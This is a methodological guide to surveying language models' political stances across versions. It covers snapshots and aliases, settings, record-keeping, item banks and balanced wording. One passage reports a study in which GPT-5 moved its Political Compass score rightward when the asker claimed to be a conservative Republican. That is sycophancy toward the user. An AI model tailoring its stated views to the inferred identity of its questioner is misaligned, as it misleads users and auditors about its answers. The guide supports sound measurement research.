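# How to design surveys that track language models' political stances across versions

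## What is being tracked: versions, stances and survey answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models, and many people ask them about politics. Developers replace the models every few months, often under the same product name. Researchers use survey tracking to find out whether a new version answers political questions differently from the old one. They ask both versions the same questions, score the answers and compare the scores.

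A difference in scores between versions is easy to find but hard to interpret, because the new version may take a different position, decline questions that the old one answered, or more often choose whichever option is listed first. Knowing how a chatbot produces political answers helps explain why each of these can happen.

### How a chatbot comes to answer a political question

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. This learning is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The resulting base model continues text and is not yet an assistant. Given a question about the capital of France, for example, it is likely to continue with a question about the capital of Germany (Timoneda 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*).

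Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers first train it on prompts paired with good responses, and between 1,000 and 13,000 pairs can be enough to teach it to follow instructions. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and human raters rank them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model. For political questions, someone has to decide what counts as the best answer, including whether to take a side, when to stay neutral and when to contradict the user. OpenAI publishes its rules in a "Model Spec" and Anthropic publishes its own in a "constitution".

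Developers add further layers after training. The system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, may include guidance on handling politics. A classifier can block a request before it reaches the model, and a filter can alter the answer before the user sees it. Developers disclose only part of this process, so, as Timoneda points out, an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

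Researchers disagree about which training step matters most for political content. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining collections, and by factors of 4.5 and 6.3 in the two post-training sets. The positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' positions (0.88 on average), but the comparison covered only eight policy issues, and the researchers do not treat it as proof of cause. In OLMo 3, the only family with data for every stage, the base model already leaned the same way politically as the finished one.

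Bladon and Bent (2026) came to a different conclusion in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They gave the base and chat versions of seven models short stories about disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country. They concede that their forced choice may not bring out preferences that a base model already has. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) offers some support for that concern. It compares a base and a post-trained Llama model and concludes that post-training leaves the underlying partisan structure intact. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also traces part of a reward model's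 preferences to the base model it is built on.

These results may all be right, since a model need not acquire its attitudes to welfare and to China at the same stage. For tracking, it is safest to assume that a change at any stage can alter the answers. The change may be a new base model, another round of post-training on the old base with new rankings and rules, or a new system prompt. Post-training costs far less than training from scratch, and a new system prompt requires no training.

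### Why outsiders want a record over time

Metaxa and Engler (2026) make the fullest case for repeated measurement in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in August 2026. They begin with a March 2026 poll in which 39 percent of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics, even if only rarely. They then list four properties that make a one-off audit inadequate. Models are dynamic, because their output varies by chance and companies may adjust them without announcing it. Their answers are ephemeral. Models are also embedded in larger products, whose filters and tools affect what the user gets. Finally, they are increasingly personalized, as chatbots store facts about each user from one conversation to the next.

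The most important property of a model version for survey design is arguably that it is ephemeral. Once a provider withdraws a version, nobody can find out how it would have answered a question that it was never asked. Timoneda could compare two releases of xAI's Grok only because conversations with the earlier one, which xAI no longer offers, had been saved.

Some records of this kind exist. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) covers 12 models and more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days, and Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman queries models every week on hundreds of topics. Such tracking is expensive because, by Metaxa and Engler's preliminary estimate, each prompt must be repeated 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Asking five models 200 questions 20 times each therefore produces 20,000 answers per wave (one complete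 administration of the survey).

Of their four concerns, a fixed survey deals directly with change and lost answers but does much less about personalization. It usually records a model's answers to an anonymous user through the developer's programming interface, and the same model may answer differently inside a search engine that gives it the user's history.

### Stance, left–right position and worldview

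Much of the literature uses the term political "bias". Ceron and colleagues, in their work on training data, prefer "stance", meaning a consistent, detectable opinion in the text a model generates, because readers tend to take "bias" as something that needs correcting. They apply the word to whole topics and policy issues. For tracking, a stance needs a narrower definition, as the position a model's answers express on one item. An item is a single survey question or statement, including its wording and answer options.

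A stance on one item is narrower than a general position on the left–right scale, which is itself narrower than a worldview. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) say that a model shows political bias if it reliably prefers one side on a particular policy, and has a worldview only if its preferences also fit together across policies. They took 239 statements from voting advice applications, the online questionnaires that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. To each they added paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning. They also swapped the order of the answer labels and sampled 30 responses to every prompt. A statement counted towards a model's profile only if the model gave the same verdict throughout.

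The larger models' answers favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, which are left-wing positions. They also favoured law and order, which in Europe is mostly a right-wing position, and took no clear side on migration. These models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old. When Ceron and her later co-authors put the same collection of statements to newer open models, most of the models' answers opposed restrictive migration policy and showed only weak stances on law and order. These differences do not establish drift, because the models came from different developers and the later study was not limited to statements that had passed every test.

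If a new version moves half a point to the left on welfare and half a point to the right on policing, and the survey has equally many items on each topic, the version's left–right average stays the same. A program that stored only the average would miss both shifts and could not recover them later. Storing the score for each item preserves them, and the average can still be calculated when needed.

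### Whether a model "holds" a stance

Survey researchers assume that people's answers report their opinions, but whether language models have opinions to report is disputed. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, cautions that words such as "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations under several philosophical theories. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which makes it possible to describe what a system does without first settling whether it really believes anything.

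The experimental evidence is divided too. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models form coherent value systems and that this coherence grows with scale. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested that claim more strictly. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 comparison statements. A ladder passed against a comparison statement if the model never chose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning off and 59 percent with it on, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 74 percent with reasoning on. A single small dip is enough to fail, so these figures probably overstate the models'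 inconsistency. Still, they fit poorly with the claim that models have coherent values that become more coherent with scale.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. On the personality inventory, 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models came from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item was about, compared with 9 to 16 percent among humans. None of the questionnaires was political, and the tendency was weaker in the most capable models, but political questionnaires often use the same agree–disagree format.

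Asking the models themselves does not help. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined 100 replies in which models had failed to pick an option on a political questionnaire. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Several of the same models picked an option when given a firmer instruction. The paper recommends making local claims about behaviour in a particular kind of use, rather than global claims about a model's opinions.

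Tracking can follow that advice without settling the philosophical question, because it only needs a stable pattern of answers under stated conditions. These include the question's wording, the answer options, the language, the model's settings and how much the model is told about the user. Any claim about a model's stance has to state these conditions because they can greatly change the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, added one sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. GPT-5's average on the Political Compass Test, a popular 62-item questionnaire, went from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Researchers don't need to decide which average is the true one, since either can serve as a baseline if the next wave of the survey asks in the same way.

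Surveys should also check stability item by item. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tried five prompting techniques on nine models and 24 political issues, and found that some positions changed while others held under all five. Even a position that is stable in a survey may not carry over to other uses. *Think Again!* (2025) warns that a model that states a pro-life view may not reflect it in the advice it gives a user.

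### One item, two versions

Törnberg and Schimmel use two steps to score statements that have four answer options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They first score strong agreement as +2, agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and strong disagreement as −2. They then multiply this score by the item's direction, which is +1 if agreeing is the right-wing answer and −1 if it is the left-wing one. For example, agreeing with "Childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week" is the left-wing answer, so "agree" becomes −1. The table shows invented results for 20 runs (repetitions) with each of two versions.

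| Answer | Score | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Agree | −1 | 14 | 9 |
| Disagree | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| Strongly disagree | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal (takes no position) | none | 0 | 6 |
| Average stance score | | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Engagement rate (share of answers that take a position) | | 100% | 70% |

The new version scores half a point further to the right. That much is arithmetic. Whether its stance has changed is another matter, because *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), summing up earlier research, lists phrasing, answer format, the order of labels, personas and the user's identity alongside the model version as things that shift a measured position. An observed difference between two versions can contain six parts:

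- A change of stance: under the same conditions, the new version expresses a different position on the same item.
- A change in which items are answered: the two versions decline different questions, so their averages rest on different sets of answers, as happened between the two Grok releases.
- A change in reaction to format: the new version responds differently to the wording, the order of the options or hints about who is asking, although the content of the item is the same.
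- An effect of training on the items: the survey questions, or material derived from them, found their way into the new version's training and shaped its answers to those questions in particular.
- A change in the service or the scoring: the provider altered the system prompt, filters or settings around the model, or the researchers altered the way they turn answers into numbers.
- Random variation: a model picks its words partly by chance, so even one version surveyed twice will rarely get exactly the same score.

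The parts can overlap. For instance, a new system prompt changes the service but may show up as extra refusals. This is a nuisance for someone studying the underlying model, but it may be the change to report if the aim is to know what a product's users read.

Several of the six could have contributed to the gap in the childcare example. The new version took no position in six runs. If it had answered "strongly agree" in all six, its average would have been −0.95, almost the same as the old version's. With so few runs, chance could also produce a gap of this size.

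A change in reaction to format is harder to spot, and a formula from Meyer and colleagues makes it visible. Adapted to the −2 to +2 scale, it reads

$$s = \theta + k\,b + e,$$

where $s$ is the score, $\theta$ the position on the issue, $k$ the item's direction (+1 or −1), $b$ the model's general readiness to agree with whatever statement it gets, and $e$ random noise. For the childcare item $k$ is −1. If the new version is half a point less ready to agree with statements of any sort, $b$ falls by 0.5 and the score rises by 0.5, with no change in $\theta$ at all. More runs of the same item would only confirm the half point. A second item that puts the opposite case, say "Parents should pay for childcare themselves", could tell the two explanations apart: a real move to the right would raise its score, and a weaker habit of agreeing would lower it.

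## Keeping the model's identity and settings on record

The childcare example assumed that "old version" and "new version" each named one definite system. In practice, researchers send a question, a model name and some settings to the provider's application programming interface (API, the channel through which other software uses a model). The provider can change the system that the name refers to. It can also change the defaults it applies to any settings the researchers leave blank.

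### Which names stay fixed

A snapshot is a model version with a dated or otherwise fixed identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different version, and it can look like a snapshot's identifier. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI routes "gpt-5.6" to "gpt-5.6-sol". Google offers names ending in "latest" and repoints them with each release, after two weeks' notice by email. It moved "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash that May, so surveys of that alias in February and June would have tested different models under the same name.

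Names without "latest" can also start pointing to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for "gemini-3.7-flash", a model it had released only in August, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A survey script written in September and still running in November could have recorded Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers under the older model's name. APIs usually return a model name with each answer, and a tracking program should save both that name and the one it requested.

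A snapshot fixes a model's weights but not the software around them. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a fixed model name and slightly alter the model's behaviour. Some providers change more than that. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints (a given model at a given provider) every hour for more than four months. The researchers requested one token each time, along with the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens, and looked for lasting shifts in those probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

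The method picks up very small changes, so these results do not show that any political answers moved. A tracking program could still use it to flag possible model changes between survey waves, but only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which many do not. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones and tries it on 131 endpoints. Public documentation is a poor substitute because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, it may describe a model that users no longer get.

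### The API and the consumer app

Most people use a model through an app, where the provider adds its own system prompt, filters and tools. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares API and chat access for seven systems on nine benchmarks. Every system was less accurate on average through the chat interface, by a mean of 3.4%. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap between API and chat was larger than the difference between two model versions. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the gap was 19%, while the two versions differed by 9%.

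Those benchmarks measure accuracy, and the gap for political answers could be smaller or larger. Still, researchers who survey the old version through the API and the new one through the app could easily mistake a difference between the two routes for a change in the model. Each route therefore needs its own data series. The API suits the main series because researchers control more of the conditions there, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cautions that it is not what chatbot users encounter. Claims about what the public reads therefore need answers from the app.

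Researchers should record the system prompt word for word, or write "none" if there isn't one. Grok had three incidents on X in 2025 after rogue employees or faulty updates altered its system prompt. Researchers who survey a model through an API write the system prompt themselves and can keep it constant. They usually can't do this in an app, so the best they can do is save whatever version the provider publishes, with the date.

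Web search and memory should be off in the main series, and every item should start a new conversation. With search on, a model's answer can change because the news has changed. In a study of a product that always searches, the program should save the search queries and the pages returned.

### Reasoning effort and sampling settings

Many current models reason step by step before they answer, and users can set how much reasoning they do. The default can change between versions. Google lowered it from "high" in Gemini 3 Flash Preview to "medium" in Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a survey that left the setting blank would have compared one version at high effort with another at medium. This could affect the stances a survey records, since Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's preferences were more consistent with reasoning on.

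Sometimes a setting available in one version is missing from another. GPT-5.6 can answer with reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists low, medium and high effort for that model and rules out "minimal", the default for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In such cases, a survey can use a level that both versions accept. Even then, "medium" is only the provider's label, and two versions may do quite different amounts of reasoning at that level.

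Sampling settings govern how a model picks each token. Temperature sets how far it strays from the likeliest choice, and zero means that it should always take the likeliest. Top-k limits the choice to the k likeliest tokens, and top-p to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to p. Older studies often set the temperature to zero to make their results repeatable. The main providers have largely withdrawn that option:

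| Provider | Temperature and related settings in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The API version of 21 October 2026 rejects them for all models. Earlier API versions reject any non-default value for Claude 4.7 and later. |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 models accept them only with reasoning off, which rules out GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. |
| Google | The API ignores them from Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and will return an error for future generations. |

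Google's arrangement is the easiest to overlook, because a script can send and log "temperature 0" even though the setting has no effect on the answers. A new survey should leave these settings at their defaults for every model version, including old ones that still accept other values, and repeat each item to account for randomness.

### Open-weight models

Researchers who download a model can keep it indefinitely, even after its developer retires it, but they have to record more about it. They need to record the exact revision of the weights, because the developer may replace files in the online repository. They also need to record the quantization (how coarsely the software rounds the weights to save memory) and the chat template (which marks where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end), because both can change the model's answers. A hosting company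 makes all these choices for its users and may change them without notice, so it is best to treat the same open model at two hosts as two systems until a comparison shows otherwise.

### What near-daily questioning found in 2024

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, shows how much can change under one model name in four months. The researchers wrote 573 questions about the election and put each in 22 forms, one plain and the others with additions such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". Another 32 unrelated benchmark questions brought the total to 12,638 prompts. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, the researchers sent most of these to 12 models every day. Eight of the models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had no internet access. One was a Perplexity model with built-in search, and three were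 offline models the researchers had connected to Google search. The project collected over 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, and cost about $33,500 on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

Cen and colleagues used dated snapshots for two of the Anthropic models. For OpenAI and Google they used undated names, to follow whichever version those companies were offering at the time. They set the temperature to zero for the offline models, asked for answers of at most 100 words and cut them off at 128 tokens. They left out consumer chatbots, partly because of usage limits and partly because the apps remember past chats, which would have forced them to open new accounts every day.

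The survey used three types of questions to separate changes in the models from changes in the world. The 158 "endogenous" questions had answers that the campaign should not affect, such as what the debate over healthcare had been about before 2024. The 415 "exogenous" questions had answers that could reflect events, such as which candidate voters trusted more on the economy. The benchmark questions covered mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, and were unrelated to the election. A change in all three types suggests an update to the whole system, while a change in the election questions alone might come from new election safeguards. The offline models are a second control, because news could affect their answers only if the provider changed something.

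The researchers then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how far it lay from the model's average answer to the same question:

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{u_t \cdot \bar{u}}{\lVert u_t \rVert \, \lVert \bar{u} \rVert},$$

where $u_t$ is the embedding on day $t$ and $\bar{u}$ the average over the whole period. If $d_t$ jumps and stays at its new level across many questions, the answers changed on that day. The measure is blind to political direction, so it cannot replace a stance score.

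The offline models showed three such step changes. On 2 October only GPT-4o's answers jumped, because OpenAI had moved the name "gpt-4o" from its May snapshot to its August one. The researchers found no clear cause for the other two. One appeared in Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 September, although the researchers were querying a dated snapshot. The day before, the model had described its forecast of Kamala Harris's ratings as "net unfavorable"; that day it wrote of "the challenges she faces in public perception". Only the exogenous questions showed this step, which by itself would suggest that the news had caused it, but the model was offline, so the researchers needed both controls.

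The step on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Two rival companies are unlikely to have made similar changes on the same day, so the study's own software may well be the cause. The study's Perplexity model changed versions that day, and somebody may have edited the code for that reason. The paper does not make this connection, and it may be a coincidence. Saving the code version with each day's run would make this easy to check.

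Between the steps, the answers also fluctuated irregularly, more in Gemini 1.0 Pro than in Claude 3 Haiku, even with the temperature at zero and no internet access. The researchers could not identify the cause. It may be rounding error, which can vary with the number of requests a server processes in a batch. These tiny numerical differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses.

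The models' associations between candidates and traits shifted after Harris's nomination in August, and Joe Biden became less associated with every trait except "incompetent". That result pools all the models, and the researchers do not attribute it to the nomination. They left to later work the question of whether the models' political leanings changed over time.

### Surveying old versions before they disappear

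OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*, and is giving exactly 60 for Claude Opus 4.5. Google promises two weeks' notice for preview models, but it announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview in its changelog only 11 days ahead.

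A program that runs a wave every three months could miss the whole period between a model's retirement notice and its shutdown. It should survey each version in full soon after release, check the retirement lists every week and run an overlap wave when a notice appears. Anthropic is preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point, but surveys can't rely on that.

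In an overlap wave, researchers put the same items to the old and new versions during the same days, with the same code and settings. They mix the requests in random order, so that a change in the service halfway through affects both versions about equally. Suppose the old version scored −1.00 in March, and a September overlap wave gives −0.80 for the old version and −0.50 for the new one. The apparent change since March then splits into two parts:

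$$\underbrace{-0.50-(-1.00)}_{+0.50} \;=\; \underbrace{-0.50-(-0.80)}_{+0.30} \;+\; \underbrace{-0.80-(-1.00)}_{+0.20}.$$

The old version itself moved by 0.20, so that part of the shift must come from the service, the researchers' procedure or chance. Only the remaining 0.30 is a difference between the two versions under the same conditions, and it too includes some noise. If the new version no longer accepts the March settings, the researchers should survey the old version twice in September, once with the March settings and once with settings that both versions accept. They can then compare the first set of answers with the earlier results and the second with the new version's answers.

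An overlap wave cannot remove differences that the provider introduces for only one version, such as a safety filter on the new model. API users get the model and the filter together, so the comparison is still valid for the service, though not for the weights alone.

Researchers also need to keep the raw answers. Cen and colleagues noticed another sudden change around 11 October, in the GPT-4o model they had connected to Google search. Reading the answers showed that more of them were being cut off at the 128-token limit before reaching the point, which may explain the change. Scores alone would not have revealed this. Raw answers can also be scored again when researchers improve their rules or replace the judge model (a language model that scores free-text answers).

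### A record sheet for every wave

Most of these fields can be filled in automatically. Fields that stay the same throughout a wave need to be saved only once, and the rest need to be saved with each answer.

| Field | What to save |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the survey | Wave, run, date and time |
| Item | Identifier, exact wording, option order and language |
| Model name | Name requested, name returned, and whether it was a snapshot or an alias on that day |
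| Route | Provider, API or app, and API version |
| System prompt | Full text, or "none" |
| Request | Everything sent to the model, in its original form |
| Reasoning effort | Level set, and the provider's default at the time |
| Sampling settings | Values sent, if any, and whether the API accepted, ignored or rejected them |
| Length | Token limit, and whether the answer reached it |
| Search and tools | On or off; if on, the search queries and the pages returned |
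| Memory | Confirmation of a new conversation; for apps, also the account type and memory setting |
| Open-weight models | Weight revision, quantization, chat template, software version and hardware |
| Raw answer | Complete text, with any error messages and retries |
| Code and scoring | Version of the survey code, scoring rules, and the judge model's snapshot and prompt |
| Life of the version | Release date, announced retirement date, and a dated copy of the provider's documentation |

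## Building a fixed item bank and replacing items that age

To compare model versions, researchers need to record each model's identity and settings, and keep the questions the same or change them in a controlled way. They therefore need an item bank before the first wave, listing every item they may use with its wording, topic and scoring direction. If they choose questions after seeing some answers, they can easily end up with the ones that show a shift, even without meaning to.

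### Choosing topics and writing items

Researchers first have to decide what political space the items should cover. The simplest is a single left–right line. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) uses an economic and a cultural dimension, because recent political science suggests that two dimensions describe the American public better than one. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) uses five for 155 countries. Researchers who store every item's score can regroup the items later, so the number of dimensions probably matters less than the choice of country. Gun rights divide left from right in the United States but are a minor issue in most of Europe. Because of such differences, *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) limits its questionnaire to American liberalism and conservatism.

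Topics should come from a wide pool of proposals, not from researchers' hunches about where models are biased. The team behind Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, collected over 1,500 proposals for the 2019 federal election, according to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025). The team reduces such proposals to a survey of 45 to 75 questions, and academics and selected users check the draft. Wachter and colleagues began with 17 subcategories, including taxation, welfare benefits and immigration. Eight experts and peers accepted, reworded or rejected each statement, and the final list had 105 statements. A tracking program could combine the two methods by collecting proposals widely, sorting them by topic and drawing at random within each topic.

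The usual rules of survey writing apply to the wording of items. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends simple, concrete language and one question at a time, and warns against double negatives. It also cites a 2005 poll to show how phrasing can affect answers. In that poll, 51 percent of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44 percent favoured letting doctors help them commit suicide.

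Because of such effects, each topic needs several items. Here are six invented ones on childcare:

| | Agreeing is the left-wing answer | Agreeing is the right-wing answer |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | Paying for childcare is the government's responsibility. | Parents should pay for childcare themselves. |
| Proposal for change | The government should make childcare free for three days a week. | The government should end childcare subsidies for high earners. |
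| Defence of current policy | The government should protect childcare subsidies from budget cuts. | Childcare subsidies are high enough as they are. |

With six items on each of 17 topics, the bank would hold 102.

Researchers should write down how they will score each item before they collect any answers. Coders can disagree even about whether a statement is left or right. Two members of Faulborn's team labelled statements independently, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If coders still disagree about an item after discussion, the program can track it separately and leave it out of the left–right average. *What Societies Are Polarized About* determines direction using respondents simulated by a language model. That may work for human surveys, but in model tracking it would make the scoring depend on the kind of system under study.

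### Balancing left-worded and right-worded statements

The two columns of the childcare table protect against a habit of agreeing. A "left-worded" statement is one where agreement is the left-wing answer, and a "right-worded" statement is the reverse. In the earlier formula, a score combined the model's position $\theta$ with its readiness to agree, $b$. Averaged over a whole survey, it comes to about

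$$\bar{s} = \theta + (p_R - p_L)\,b,$$

where $p_R$ and $p_L$ are the shares of right-worded and left-worded items. When the shares are equal, $b$ drops out.

Suppose two versions both have a position of −0.50, but the old one has a readiness to agree of 0.40 and the new one has none.

| Items | Old version | New version | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-worded | −0.90 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
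| Right-worded | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Survey with 8 left-worded and 2 right-worded | −0.74 | −0.50 | +0.24 |
| Survey with 5 of each | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The lopsided survey shows a move to the right that did not happen. Recoding the answers so that a higher number always means further right does not help, because the scores are already coded that way. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) recodes its items this way and also collects free-text answers, partly because a tendency to agree might affect answers in the agree–disagree format.

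The balanced survey also gives an estimate of the habit, $b$, which is half the gap between the right-worded and left-worded averages. For the old version, $b$ is (−0.10 + 0.90)/2 = 0.40. A program can report it next to the stance score in every wave.

Language models do not always lean towards agreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts. In English, replacing a neutral choice between two labels with a yes/no question raised the number of answers for the second option, now "no", by 31 to 203 percent. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, but the English figures better fit a tendency to disagree. When the question was whether the model *disagreed*, so that "no" meant agreement, all five gave fewer "no" answers than their neutral choices implied. The texts were not political, and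 the German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Balanced wording cancels a lean towards either "yes" or "no", provided that each answer word means the same thing throughout the survey.

Balancing left-worded and right-worded statements may not exactly cancel a model's habit of agreeing, because a version that already strongly agrees with every left-worded statement has no room to agree more. Good opposites are also hard to write. One statement in Faulborn's study praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. Its opposite, written by GPT-4, calls for a democratic leader who works well with parliament and answers to voters. This combines two demands, and people on both the left and the right could agree with it. Pew prefers to have people choose between two opposing statements, which avoids the habit of agreeing but makes the order of the options matter more.

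### Problems with the Political Compass Test

Many studies use the Political Compass Test instead of writing their own items. It scores respondents from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Faulborn and colleagues object that there is little documentation of how its makers developed the statements or whom they tested them on. Some statements are loaded, and others have little to do with politics, such as one about whether astrology explains many things accurately.

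The test also has many more social statements than economic ones. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) uses the usual scoring, in which 18 statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. A plain average over all the statements would therefore mostly reflect social attitudes, and the economic score can depend on a handful of answers. When the researchers compared Spanish and English results, five items accounted for 57 percent of all the movement on the economic axis. When they repeated the comparison with another popular questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, answers still differed between languages, but not always in the same models or the same direction.

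*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning, a further round of training, can significantly change a model's Compass score, and that political and neutral training texts did not produce different shifts. New versions have usually had extra training, so their Compass scores could move even if nobody set out to change their politics. The paper found the same with a similar test, 8 Values, so the problem may not be limited to the Compass. The Compass statements have also been online for years, so they are likely to be in training data.

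*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the Compass test a consistent and tractable basis for large comparisons, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on other questionnaires. This argument is reasonable for finding out whether a model leans left at all, but weaker for detecting a shift of a few tenths of a point between two versions. To connect its results with older studies, a program can run the Compass as a separate series and keep it out of the main average.

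### A better-documented questionnaire

Faulborn and colleagues tested how much the choice of questionnaire matters. They built a set of 89 items by adding statements from the Compass to items on political leaning from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They define ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas, so a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite does not count as politically biased.

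GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase and a political opposite of each of the 89 statements, and one of the researchers checked them all. The team combined the original, paraphrase and opposite with ten ways of introducing the question, which made 30 prompts per statement. They gave each prompt to 11 models three times: nine base and chat models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That produced 88,110 responses (30 × 3 × 11 × 89).

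Most of the responses were free text, so the researchers trained a classifier on 1,320 hand-labelled answers to sort them into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated. They discarded every label with a confidence below 0.9, about a third of the data. The results therefore rest on at most 59,000 or so answers. For statements on each side $d$ (left or right), they calculated

$$B_d = P_{\text{agree},d} - P_{\text{disagree},d}, \qquad \text{total bias} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2},$$

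where the $P$s are shares of the valid answers. The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has $B_{\text{left}} = B_{\text{right}} = 1$ and a total of zero, so the formula cancels a habit of agreeing in the same way as a balanced survey.

None of the models was clearly on the right. Base models scored close to zero, though with wide margins of error. The chat models in all three open families were further left than their base versions. GPT-4 was near the centre, and GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left by comparison, but even the most biased models were far from the end of the scale.

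The two questionnaires gave the same general picture but different results for individual models. GPT-3.5 scored further left on the Compass than on the World Values Survey items, and one Llama model and both Mistral models showed larger cultural bias on the Compass. The rank correlation between the two questionnaires (Kendall's tau) was 0.6 for cultural bias and 0.71 for economic bias. With 11 models there are 55 pairs, so the questionnaires gave opposite results for which model was further left in about 11 pairs on the cultural dimension and 8 on the economic one.

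Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the Compass exaggerates some models' bias, but this assumes that the World Values Survey items measure that bias correctly. The two sets of items also cover different issues. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 agreed with a Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey item that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The researchers blame the framing, but a person could hold both views, and a model that tends to agree would accept both statements anyway. Whatever the explanation, if a survey had included only one of these items, the choice of item would have determined which side of the welfare debate GPT-3.5 was placed on.

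The models in this study are old, and the researchers stress that their results do not discredit earlier work with the Compass. The World Values Survey is still the better source for a new item bank, because its documentation lets others check where the questions came from.

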